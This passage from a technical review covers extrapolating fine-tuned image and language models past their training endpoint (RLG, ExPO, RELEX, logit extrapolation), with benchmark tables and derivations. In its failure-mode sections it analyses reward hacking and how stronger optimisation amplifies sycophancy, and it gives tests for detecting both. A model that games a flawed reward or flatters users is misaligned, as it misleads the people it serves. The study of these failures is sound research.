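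*When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026) treats the guidance scale as part of the definition of the base model, because the scale determines which behaviour the reference in RL preserves. The paper uses the standard scale of 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and cautions against scales that extrapolate too far over a long RL run. Tests of RLG should likewise report the guidance scale used in training and in generation, because the same two networks can define different mixtures at different scales.

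### Independent tests and related methods

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) provide the closest independent test in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*. They mixed RL-fine-tuned image models with their bases on ImageNet, where the model receives a class label instead of a written prompt. They tested w from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25 and varied the range of noise levels at which they applied the mixing. They used 50 sampling steps with a more accurate solver and measured fidelity by comparing 50,000 generated images with real ones.

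Weights above 1 gave the highest reward but the worst fidelity, with very bright, white images. The mixture generally did worse than ordinary classifier-free guidance. Extrapolation raised the reward, as Jin and colleagues also found, but with a larger drawback than they reported. The RLG experiments had no comparable measure of fidelity, so similar damage could have gone unnoticed there, though class-label models may also behave differently from Stable Diffusion.

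For some rewards, a loss of fidelity above w = 1 follows from the mathematics. Beltran-Velez and colleagues train a classifier to tell real images from the base model's and use its log-odds as the reward. With an ideal classifier and β = 1, the fine-tuned model reproduces the distribution of real images, q, and the geometric mixture is

$$m_w(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(x)^{1-w}\,q(x)^{w}.$$

If the base model differs from q, the mixture matches the real images only at w = 1. Above that, it exaggerates the differences between real images and the base model's. A preference reward has no such natural stopping point, so the right w is harder to recognise.

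Training on this reward also made the ImageNet models more realistic. Training them on human preferences afterward reached a better combination of reward and fidelity than the same training from the original base. Excess brightness and saturation both fell. Developers may therefore be able to get some of the improvement they seek from a higher w by starting with a better base model.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained a Stable Diffusion 1.5 student on images from an RL-trained teacher, using the ordinary denoising loss, and the student's reward levelled off well below the teacher's. The teacher was a single model, but distilling an RLG mixture into a single image model in this way could also lose reward.

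Related forms of extrapolation show similar limits. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* tests guidance for preference alignment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Rewards generally rose up to a guidance weight of about 6 and fell beyond it, and reward gains traded off against variety and similarity to the original model. This weight may not be on the same scale as RLG's w, so 6 is not a recommendation for RLG. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) uses autoguidance, which applies the same formula as RLG to extrapolate from a weaker model past a stronger one. Its images became over-saturated above a weight of about 2.

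*RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) extrapolates without a fine-tuned model. At each step, it changes the attention inside one network layer to lower the reward, then moves the image away from the resulting prediction. Jeon and Kim prove that, for small changes, this raises the estimated reward by the extrapolation weight times the drop in reward caused by the attention change. The method needs a differentiable reward and some backpropagation at every step, but no RL run or second model. On two versions of the image generator FLUX.2, it achieved the highest target reward of the methods compared, in 30–65% less time than methods that use full reward gradients or search among candidates. However, it was evaluated on the same score it optimised, either PickScore or an aesthetic score, which is also the main weakness of the evidence for RLG. None of these tests covers video.

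## Extrapolating past the end of training in language models

Researchers have also extrapolated language models past w = 1, mostly by changing the weights. Some move a fully trained model's weights further from the base model's, along the line through both. Others stop RL early and use the weight change so far to predict the weights a full run would have reached.

### ExPO

*Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExPO, which is weight mixing with w above 1. It adds (w − 1)Δ to the parameters of a model trained with DPO or RLHF, where Δ is again the change from the supervised checkpoint.

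The idea came from interpolation, which usually produced a model with a reward between those of the two original models. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that the aligned model might itself lie between the other model and a better one.

They support this with a first-order approximation. Let Q(θ) measure how well a model with parameters θ matches human preferences. For a small step past the fine-tuned model,

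$$Q(\theta_w)\approx Q(\theta_{\text{ft}})+(w-1)\,\nabla Q(\theta_{\text{ft}})\cdot\Delta.$$

Extrapolation therefore improves quality if quality was still increasing in the direction of Δ when training stopped. Zheng and colleagues think this is likely, because the KL penalty limits how far training moves the model and the reward reaches the model only through noisy labels on sampled text.

For the training reward, the KL penalty strengthens the argument. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, the slope of the reward along Δ equals β times the slope of the KL divergence. Moving further from the base normally increases the divergence, so a small step should also increase the reward. No similar argument guarantees that quality will increase, and the approximation does not show how large a step is safe.

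To choose the step size, Zheng and colleagues generated responses to about 1,000 held-out prompts at several weights from 1.1 to 1.5. They kept the weight with the highest average score from a reward model that was not used to train the tested models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this search can run on one 24 GB GPU.

### Results on twelve open models

The table shows the change from w = 1 to the chosen weight. AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K changes are in percentage points, and MT-Bench is scored out of 10.

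| Model | w | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 1.3 | +3.8 | +3.6 | +0.02 | +14.3 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 1.1 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.04 | +15.9 |
| Starling 7B alpha | 1.2 | +3.2 | +1.2 | +0.09 | −0.7 |
| Starling 7B beta | 1.5 | +3.0 | +0.7 | +0.08 | −0.9 |
| Snorkel 7B | 1.3 | +4.1 | +2.4 | +0.07 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | 1.3 | +3.5 | +1.8 | +0.37 | −7.7 |
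| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.5 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.08 | +0.8 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1.5 | +7.6 | +4.4 | +0.66 | +3.4 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.5 | +10.1 | +2.4 | +0.13 | +1.5 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 1.5 | +3.0 | +1.5 | +0.03 | −0.6 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 1.5 | +4.3 | +2.1 | +0.26 | +0.5 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 1.5 | +7.6 | +4.5 | +0.24 | −3.2 |

All twelve models improved on both chat benchmarks. The average AlpacaEval gain was 4.4 points before the correction for length and 2.1 after it, so about half of the raw gain came from the judge's bias toward longer answers. On MT-Bench, seven of the twelve gains were below 0.1. Seven models ended up at w = 1.5, the highest weight searched, so even larger steps might have scored higher on the reward model.

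Scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, rose for six models and fell for six. The largest drop was in the Llama 3 model, from 67.3% to 59.6%. The large gains on the Zephyr models are puzzling because Liu and colleagues raised a similar model's GSM8K score by moving it in the opposite direction, towards its base. If moving in either direction helps, the low starting score may partly reflect something other than lost mathematical ability, such as answer format.

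### Where ExPO did not help

Extrapolation failed when the second model had not come from preference training on the first. Extrapolating from a pretrained model past its supervised version made responses worse. Extrapolating from one supervised model past another produced a model that collapsed when the two had different pretrained bases, and gave no benefit when they had the same base. Extrapolating with two separately released RLHF versions of Gemma 7B also gave no benefit. Zheng and colleagues suggest that quality along the line between separately trained models may peak before the second model, so extrapolating past that model moves further from the peak.

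Among suitable pairs, the gain depended on how the second model was trained. Zheng and colleagues ran DPO from the same supervised model on different shares of the same preference data, with β fixed at 0.01, then searched for the best extrapolation weight for each resulting model. The scores are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Share of data | Best w | Win rate at w = 1 (%) | Win rate at best w (%) |
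|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 9 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 17.3 | 20.2 |

Extrapolating from a model trained on 20% of the data beat the fully trained model. Extrapolating from one trained on 40% gained only two points, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had learned to write longer responses as a shortcut. Preferred responses in the training data average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, so a model can improve on the training objective just by writing more. Even a small step past w = 1 made the 40% model's responses much longer without a lasting increase in reward. Training on the 20% sample with a higher learning rate or for more passes also reduced what extrapolation could add.

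### Nearly straight training paths in RLVR

ExPO uses only the first and last checkpoints of a training run. RLVR runs often save many checkpoints in between, so researchers can check whether training follows a straight line. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three RL algorithms, including GRPO.

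They fitted a line to each weight's value against the training step and computed R², the share of the variance the line explains. The median R² across weights was between 0.73 and 0.87, depending on the run. To test the outputs, they had the base model write solutions to competition problems, then measured the log-probability that each later checkpoint gave to every token of those same solutions. Lines fitted to these log-probabilities had a median R² between 0.73 and 0.84. The log-probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" rose steadily, while those of tokens in routine arithmetic hardly changed.

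An R² of 0.7 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random walk with no preferred direction has an average R² of about 0.44 when fitted against time. The RLVR values are still clearly higher, so most weights do seem to drift in a consistent direction. A supervised run had a median of 0.43, but the comparison is weak because that run used a different model and dataset from most of the RL runs and a learning rate up to a thousand times as high.

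Wang and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The paths stayed nearly straight with a learning rate ten times as high, with plain gradient descent instead of the AdamW optimiser, and with RL starting from a pretrained model that had no supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the straightness to noise in the reward. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, based only on the final answer, so a correct step loses probability if a later mistake makes the final answer wrong. Over many updates, these errors largely cancel, leaving a push towards patterns that are common in successful responses.

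They also prove that the average GRPO update stays close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;v,$$

where p is the success rate and v is the average gradient of the log-probability of successful responses at the start of training. The direction v is fixed, and the factor in front stays between 0.5 and 2 while p is between 0.2 and 0.8. The proof assumes that these gradients barely change during training, which builds in much of the straightness. It also concerns the average update, which contains no sampling noise, so it does not test the noise explanation.

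In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues randomly flipped the sign of the loss on some tokens during supervised fine-tuning. This raised the median R² of the weights from 0.43 to 0.58, though too much noise lowered it again. Noise therefore probably contributes to the higher R² under RLVR, but 0.58 is still well below the RLVR values.

### Replacing training steps with extrapolation

If the path is nearly straight, two early checkpoints can predict a later one. For checkpoints at steps t₀ and t₁ and a target step T, Wang and colleagues use weight mixing with

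$$w=\frac{T-t_0}{t_1-t_0},$$

where the checkpoint at t₀ takes the place of the base model. With checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked when the target was around step 900, or w = 3, and fell beyond that.

To go further, they alternate between training and extrapolation. In each cycle, they train the model with RL for m steps, then apply the average change per step n times without training. They measure a new direction in the next cycle, so errors have less time to build up.

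The reported 6.1-fold speed-up comes from cycles of 20 RL steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones. The model passed 38% on AIME after 180 RL steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training. Those nine cycles comprise 1,080 steps including the extrapolated ones, so an extrapolated step improved the model about as much as an RL step. Reaching 40% took 900 RL steps in cycles of 100 RL steps and 100 extrapolated ones, a speed-up of only 1.6-fold. Both speed-ups count only RL steps and were measured on a single benchmark.

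Raising the learning rate does not have the same effect as extrapolation. A tenfold increase lowered AIME accuracy from 42% to 32%. A single gradient has a correlation below 0.03 with the long-run direction, so a larger learning rate mostly amplifies noise, whereas extrapolation averages over many steps before amplifying the change.

### RELEX

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change in a weight matrix during training into simple components, ordered by size. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest component and rescaled it to the size of the full change. On average, this recovered about 99% of the RL-trained models' reasoning performance. The pattern did not appear after supervised fine-tuning or distillation. Their method, AlphaRL, predicts the final component from early checkpoints.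 It cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5 while keeping over 96% of performance.

Cai and colleagues also scaled this component in finished models. Accuracy peaked at about 0.7 times the size of the full change and then levelled off. This suggests that going past w = 1 would have improved those runs little, and that extrapolation there is mainly useful for saving training steps.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, posted in May, analyse all the early checkpoints together. Their method, RELEX, has four steps:

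1. Save a checkpoint after every step of a short RL run, and subtract the base weights from each.
2. For each weight tensor, such as one layer's attention matrix, use SVD to find the single direction v that best describes all of these changes.
3. Measure how far each checkpoint has moved along v, and fit a straight line, at + b, to these distances.
4. For a target step T, set the tensor to its base value plus (aT + b)v.

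Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps and gave each extrapolation method only the first 15% of the run, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows percentage accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.2 | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| Full RLVR | 71.5 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| RELEX | 71.6 | 85.6 | 87.4 |
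| Raw weight extrapolation | 70.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| ExPO | 67.7 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| AlphaRL | 67.3 | 80.7 | 85.0 |
| Logit extrapolation | 64.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 |

RELEX matched full RLVR training on the two smaller models and came close on the largest. Its small lead on the smaller models may come from the choice of observation window. Of the four windows tested, the reported one had the highest accuracy at step 500 on both of these models, and the others scored as low as 70.4% on one and 83.7% on the other.

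ExPO and raw weight extrapolation use the same formula if t₀ is the base model and w is the same, so the gap between their results comes from the starting checkpoint or the step size. Most of RELEX's gain also comes from extending a line in weight space. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a line fitted directly to the weights at all 75 observed checkpoints scored 70.7%, so reducing each tensor to one direction added less than a percentage point.

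Using a straight line matters more. A cubic polynomial fitted to the same 75 steps gave 17.8% accuracy at step 200 and 0.2% at step 300. By step 300, a cubic term is 64 times as large as at step 75, while a linear term is four times as large. A small neural network did about as well as the line, scoring 72.1% at step 500, but it takes more effort to fit and tune.

### Does RELEX predict the weights?

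A random walk can produce figures similar to those Wei and colleagues report. They fit a line to movement along v and report an R² above 0.98 for most tensors. In one tensor, v accounts for 81% of the variation captured by the five largest directions. For a random walk with independent, equal-sized steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps, the largest direction accounts for 84% of the variation captured by the top five, and a line fit to movement along it has an R² of 0.96.

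The comparison with the true weights fits a random walk even more closely. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues compared the change that RELEX predicts for step 500 with the change that full training made. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.35, and the predicted change was 2.7 times as large. A random walk would give 0.35 and about 2.5. Its distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so it increases by a factor of 2.6 from step 75 to step 500, while the distance along a straight line increases by a factor of nearly 6.7.

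RELEX therefore does not closely predict the trained weights, and the SVD cannot remove noise that is already in the direction it finds. Accuracy is better evidence that this direction carries a useful signal. MATH accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.6% as the target moved from step 100 to step 500, and amplified noise alone would be unlikely to produce that gain. Both findings make sense if RL makes a small, consistent change that helps on the task, along with much larger random changes that do little harm at moderate distances.

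Extrapolation is less reliable over longer distances. With 50 observed steps, all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500, although the abstract cites this extrapolation to step 1,000 as an example of continued improvement. Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 84.7% to 22.7%, far below the base model's score. Observing 125 steps instead raised its score at step 1,000 to 85.6%, but lowered that of Qwen3-4B-Base from 78.3% to 50.9%.

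### Conflicting results on logit extrapolation

Wang and colleagues also extrapolated logits, which amounts to applying DeRa to two checkpoints from one RL run. Average accuracy on four mathematics and coding benchmarks rose from 44.8% with standard RL to 46.7%, a gain of 1.9 percentage points, which they report as a relative gain of 4.2%. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, logit extrapolation came last on MATH for all three models. On average across six mathematics benchmarks, it came last for two models and beat only AlphaRL, by 0.1 points, for the third.

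Wang and colleagues used checkpoints from DeepScaleR, whose base model had already learned to write long solutions through distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Wei and colleagues instead started from models without that training and used only the first 75 or 100 steps of RL, when a model may still be learning how to present an answer. Extrapolating those early changes would exaggerate habits that later training might have corrected.

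The extrapolation also covered a long distance. Going from step 75 to step 500 takes a weight of at least 6.7, which can multiply errors in the two models' logits by more than 12. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, RELEX's prediction for step 100 scored 67.8% and logit extrapolation scored 64.9%, so logit extrapolation may even have done worse than the last checkpoint it used.

Wang and colleagues had an easier baseline to beat. They suggest that their gain came partly from avoiding the damage that RL can do late in training, and their coding results fit this. On LiveCodeBench, the standard RL model scored 17.9% and the extrapolated one 19.8%. But in their test of alternating training and extrapolation, a standard RL checkpoint scored 27.1% after only 200 steps. If the two tests used the same settings, extrapolation recovered only a little of the accuracy lost in later training.

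Evidence from a third group also favours small steps. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) sampled each token from a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. They resampled a token from the mixture at w = 1.1 if RL had lowered its log-probability by more than a threshold. Resampling 5.2% of tokens raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 52.5% to 55.3%, and resampling 20% gave 55.1%.

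Some of this gain may come from drawing again rather than from the mixture, because a second draw is also a form of extrapolation. If the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of 10%, drawing again from the trained model whenever one of them comes up would reduce that to 1%. Huang and colleagues tested redrawing from the trained model alone when the base model made the first draw. This matched the trained model's accuracy, while redrawing from the mixture exceeded it. They did not report this control for the 55.3% result.

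The three sets of results suggest that logit extrapolation can help when it takes a small step from a well-trained model, but does poorly when it takes a large step from an early checkpoint. The DeepScaleR mixture at w = 1.5 described earlier is consistent with this. A direct test would mix the same two checkpoints at several weights and compare the results with both the best and the last checkpoints from the full run.

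Weight extrapolation can also beat logit extrapolation, by 3.6 to 5.5 points on MATH, which is the opposite of the Zephyr result. At a weight of 6.7, the second-order gap between the two methods is 19 times the curvature term, so they produce quite different models. If RL moves the weights along a straight path, extending that path also reproduces how the logits curve along it, which logit extrapolation leaves out. Logit extrapolation may still be the better approximation to a lower KL coefficient.

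### Further training and a lower KL coefficient

These RLVR methods try to predict what more training would do. This is the same as lowering the KL coefficient only under further assumptions. The simplest case is the one that Huang and colleagues use to justify their method, in which the model has a separate logit for every possible response and there is no KL penalty. Each natural policy gradient step adds η times the advantage to each logit, where η is the step size and the advantage is the response's reward minus the current average. The average is the same for every response, so it cancels in the softmax. After t steps from the base model,

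$$\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\,\eta t\,r(y)}.$$

This is the tilted distribution for β = 1/(ηt). In this case, training for twice as long, halving the effective coefficient β, and mixing at w = 2 all give the same distribution.

With a KL penalty they no longer do. The same kind of update then gives

$$\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\,s_t\,r(y)},\qquad s_t=\frac{1-(1-\eta\beta)^t}{\beta},$$

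as long as ηβ is between 0 and 1. The strength s_t rises towards 1/β and levels off there. If training stops when s_t is half of that limit, mixing at w = 2 gives the optimum for β, which further training would also approach. The usual rule would wrongly label this mixture as β/2. Mixing at w = 4 does give the optimum for β/2, but no amount of further training at β can reach it.

The problem shows up in the DPO experiments with different amounts of data, where all five models used β = 0.01 but the best weight ranged from 1.3 to 26. If β/w described these mixtures, their effective coefficients would differ by a factor of 20. As in the earlier DPO comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, much of the extrapolation probably made up for training that had stopped early.

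Real RLVR also differs from the simple case. RL samples new responses as the model changes, so later training can discover and reinforce a solution that the first steps never produced. Extrapolation only extends the changes already made. When every sampled answer to a prompt is correct, GRPO's reward signal for that prompt is zero, but extrapolation keeps changing the model in the same direction. The earlier caveats about GRPO's reward scaling and KL penalty also apply.

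None of these experiments compared an extrapolated model with one retrained at a lower KL coefficient. Wei and colleagues could have, because their runs used a coefficient of 0.001. The runs that Wang and colleagues trained themselves had no KL term, so measured divergence from the base model is a better way to compare an extrapolated model with one trained for longer.

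## How extrapolation breaks down and how to detect it

Mixing at w above 1 can give bad output for four reasons. The reward may be wrong, the mixture may differ from the model that retraining would produce, extrapolation may magnify small errors in the two models, or the target distribution may not exist. These problems can have similar symptoms but need different remedies. For example, a better reward won't remove stray characters, and filtering out unlikely tokens won't stop flattery.

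### A wrong reward

Liu and colleagues tested a reward they knew to be inadequate. They trained T5-small, a small Google language model, to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset, then ran PPO at β = 0.1 with a reward based only on length. Summaries of length 40 to 50 earned 0 and all others earned −1. As w increased, the reward rose, but PaLM 2 less often preferred the summaries to those of the base model. Models retrained at β/w showed the same pattern, with similar length distributions. Mixing had correctly reproduced the effect of a lower KL coefficient, so the decline in preference was due to the reward.

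Liu and colleagues suggest that a model could earn full reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right length. In the ideal tilted distribution, however, summaries in the rewarded range keep the relative odds the base model gave them, so copies become no more likely relative to other summaries in that range. XSum's summaries are single sentences, and the base model may simply be worse at writing longer summaries.

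The same pattern appears with learned rewards. In the first round of RLHF by Wolf and colleagues, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, with each new reward model trained on all preferences collected so far, the score stayed positive at those distances. In every round, however, the distributions of training and gold rewards again grew further apart at high divergence, which the average scores partly hid. The 200-nat figure comes from a 410-million-parameter model and is not a general limit. DPO has the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes preference-based training that over-optimises before completing one pass through its data.

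A reward can correlate with true quality on the base model's outputs and still reduce quality at high w. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. Their base probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Reward and quality are positively correlated under the base model because the rare response has only 2% of the probability. At β = 0.1, average quality rises from 0.74 at w = 0 to a peak of 0.82 near w = 1.1. It then falls to 0.67 at w = 3 and 0.47 at w = 5, where the rare response makes up 86% of the output.

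In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call such a peak the hacking threshold. For a class of methods that includes the ideal mixture, average quality changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger, provided that quality, as a function of the reward, also changes direction at most once. A sweep over w could then stop at the first clear fall. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues state this result for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. For example, if the base model is N(0, 1) and the fine-tuned model is N(1, 1), the mixture is N(w, 1). With a quality of 1 + sin x, the average is 1 + 0.61 sin w, which keeps rising and falling as w increases. The condition on quality is often plausible, but it is worth testing a weight or two beyond the first peak.

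### Measuring the slope at the current weight

HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose for finding the threshold, needs outputs scored on both the training reward and true quality. With DeRa, the two models' logits can stand in for the training reward. Let d_v = f_v − b_v be the difference between the fine-tuned and base logits for token v. For each sampled response y, compute

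$$A(y)=\sum_t\Big[d_{y_t}-\sum_v m_w(v\mid s_t)\,d_v\Big],$$

where m_w is DeRa's next-token distribution. The first term is the logit difference for the token drawn at step t, and the second is the average difference over all tokens that DeRa might have drawn. The slope of average quality q is then

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w[q]=\mathbb{E}_w\big[q(y)\,A(y)\big].$$

This is the token-by-token version of the earlier covariance formula, and it holds even if training stopped before reaching its optimum. A negative result means a slightly larger w would lower quality. The test requires only responses sampled at the current w and an independent score for each. Subtracting each prompt's average quality from q reduces the noise, but the test still requires many samples when responses are long.

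The score q can also measure a specific behaviour, such as flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that stronger optimisation makes a trait more common if high-reward responses have it unusually often. In the tilted distribution at weight w, the base model's odds of a flattering response are multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{wr/\beta}\mid\text{flattering}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{wr/\beta}\mid\text{not flattering}\big]}.$$

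At high w, the few highest rewards in each group dominate these averages. Flattering responses could therefore make up most of the output despite a lower average reward, if their rewards vary more. The result of a flattery check at w = 1 may not hold at w = 2.

### Correcting the reward

Lowering w limits the damage from a wrong reward but does not correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a model that stays closer to its base is still optimising the wrong objective, and recommends correcting the reward itself. Another option is to combine several reward models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* calibrates the weights in such a combination and reports less reward hacking while preserving alignment performance.

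If the reward is right, a high w can be what users need. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical base model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral response at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. Tilting at β = 1 raises the neutral share to only 23%. Tripling the difference in reward raises it to 69%, and mixing at w = 3 would do the same.

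Wang, Lin and colleagues also derive the best reward for a developer who must keep rewards between 0 and some limit B. This reward is B for every response above a quality threshold and 0 for every response below it. The threshold equals the average quality of the resulting model's responses. A larger w, by contrast, keeps increasing the advantage of the highest-scoring responses over other good ones, which is risky if those scores are partly errors. In tests that steered models with rewards during generation, without mixing two models, the shaped reward won or tied more than 66% of comparisons on average, with GPT-4 as the judge.

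### A poor approximation

Even with a good reward, the mixture may differ from a model retrained at β/w because of the per-token error, the noise mismatch in image models or incomplete training. A training reward that falls as w rises is a clear sign of such a difference, and this happened with the large-file model in the RLG experiments. The direct test is to retrain once at β/w and compare the two models' scores and their divergence from the base.

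For DeRa, a test without retraining can isolate the per-token error. Let W be the product of a response's normalisers z_w, the same weight that sequential Monte Carlo uses. The divergence between DeRa and the whole-response mixture is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{DeRa}\,\|\,m_w\big)=\log\mathbb{E}[W]-\mathbb{E}[\log W],$$

where m_w now stands for the whole-response mixture and the averages are over DeRa's responses to one prompt. In the earlier two-token example, this comes to 0.006 at w = 2 and 0.21 at w = 5. If the divergence is close to zero but the mixture still differs from a retrained model, the cause is probably incomplete training. If it is large, averaging the quality scores with the weights W estimates how well the exact mixture would do. The estimates become unreliable when a few responses have most of the weight, which is also when the problem is worst.

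If the divergence is large, sequential Monte Carlo can correct DeRa, and corrector steps serve a similar purpose for images. But a mixture that scores well on independent measures doesn't need correcting before use. The divergence matters mainly to developers who plan to retrain at β/w and expect the same behaviour.

### Magnified errors

RL gets almost no feedback on tokens the model rarely samples, but their probabilities still shift as training changes the shared parameters. Suppose a junk token has probability 0.000001 under the base model and 0.0001 after fine-tuning. Its weight in the mixture, before rescaling, is 0.000001 × 100^w. At w = 3 this weight is 1, which is more than the 0.9 weight of a sensible token with probability 0.9 under both models. The table assumes that the two models also agree on the remaining tokens and that every position has one such junk token.

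| w | Weight of junk token | Probability of drawing it | Chance of at least one in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1% | 86% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | almost 100% |

In general, if a token has probability p after fine-tuning and fine-tuning multiplied its probability by R, its weight reaches 1 at

$$w=1+\frac{\log(1/p)}{\log R}.$$

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case from a comparison of a large pretrained model with a small one. Where "1961" was the correct continuation, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small one gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. By the formula, the weight of "NetMessage" would reach 1 at w = 2.9.

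Contrastive decoding chooses tokens by the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, and "NetMessage" had the largest difference of all. To exclude such tokens, Li and colleagues considered only those with at least α times the large model's highest next-token probability, with α = 0.1. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) writes contrastive decoding in a form that matches extrapolation, with a weight of 1 + b on the stronger model's logits and −b on the weaker model's, so w = 1 + b. Applied to a base model and its fine-tuned version, the rule is

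$$\text{mixed logit of }v=\begin{cases}(1-w)\,b_v+w\,f_v & \text{if }\pi_{\text{ft}}(v)\ge\alpha\,\max_u\pi_{\text{ft}}(u),\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the example above, the cutoff is 0.09, so the rule excludes the junk token at every w. The rule uses only the fine-tuned model's probabilities to determine which tokens are eligible, whereas top-k and top-p sampling use the mixed probabilities.

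A cutoff of α = 0.1 also removes many reasonable tokens, which reduces variety. In this case α = 0.001 would be enough. The filter changes the output at w = 1 too, so a sweep should use the same α at every weight.

The filter does not remove plausible mistakes. Suppose fine-tuning raises a wrong token from 0.01 to 0.1 and leaves the right one at 0.9. The wrong token passes the cutoff of 0.09, and at w = 3 its weight is 10, more than ten times the right token's.

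Human judges preferred contrastive decoding to top-p sampling for coherence 2.6 times as often as the reverse, averaged over several models and kinds of text. This suggests that strong extrapolation can produce good text when combined with a filter. However, the method used beam search and paired pretrained models of different sizes.

Counting how often the mixture draws a token to which the fine-tuned model gives less than, say, a thousandth of the probability of its top token can reveal magnified errors. If the count rises with w, the filter may help. If the problem disappears when both models run at higher numerical precision, rounding was probably the cause. Weight mixing has no comparable filter unless the fine-tuned model runs alongside the merged one. This is one reason to remove noise before extrapolating, as methods such as RELEX try to do.

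### A mixture that does not exist

Extrapolation can also ask for something that is not a probability distribution. Let the base model be N(0, 1) and the fine-tuned model N(0, v), with v above 1. Multiplying their densities with exponents 1 − w and w gives

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2}\left[1-\frac{w(v-1)}{v}\right]\right).$$

The bracket is the inverse of the mixture's variance. It reaches zero at w = v/(v − 1), which is w = 2 when v = 2. At or above that w, the unnormalised density has an infinite integral, so no rescaling can turn it into a probability distribution. Retraining with a KL coefficient of β/w would not solve this, because the KL-regularised objective has no optimum at that coefficient.

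An image sampler gives no warning of this. With perfect models and very small steps, RLG's deterministic sampler produces a variance of v^w. The table compares this variance with the target variance for v = 2.

| w | Target variance | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1.9 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 2 | none | 4 |
| 3 | none | 8 |

Language models have a finite vocabulary, so DeRa's next-token distribution always exists. The mixture over whole responses may not, because responses can be arbitrarily long. Suppose the base model ends its response after each token with a probability of 2%, the fine-tuned model does so with a probability of 1%, and they otherwise agree. Their responses then average 50 and 100 tokens. Each additional token multiplies a response's weight in the mixture by 0.98^(1−w) × 0.99^w, which reaches 1 at about w = 1.99. Beyond that, weight grows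 with length without limit, so the mixture doesn't exist. DeRa can still generate responses, but their average length grows to about 200 tokens at w = 2, 400 at w = 3 and 1,650 at w = 5.

One sign that the target doesn't exist is that results depend on settings that should hardly matter, such as the maximum response length or, for an image model, the number of corrector steps. A user can test for this by increasing these settings and checking whether the outputs stabilize. If the outputs keep getting longer or more extreme, the remedy is to lower w.

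In the ideal case, a reward with an upper limit prevents the problem. For rewards between 0 and B, Wang, Lin and colleagues bound the divergence of the optimal model by a multiple of B/β, and at weight w this bound grows in proportion to w. A real fine-tuned model can still have an unbounded implicit reward, as in the length example, so a bounded training reward may not prevent the problem in practice.

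### An example with two failures

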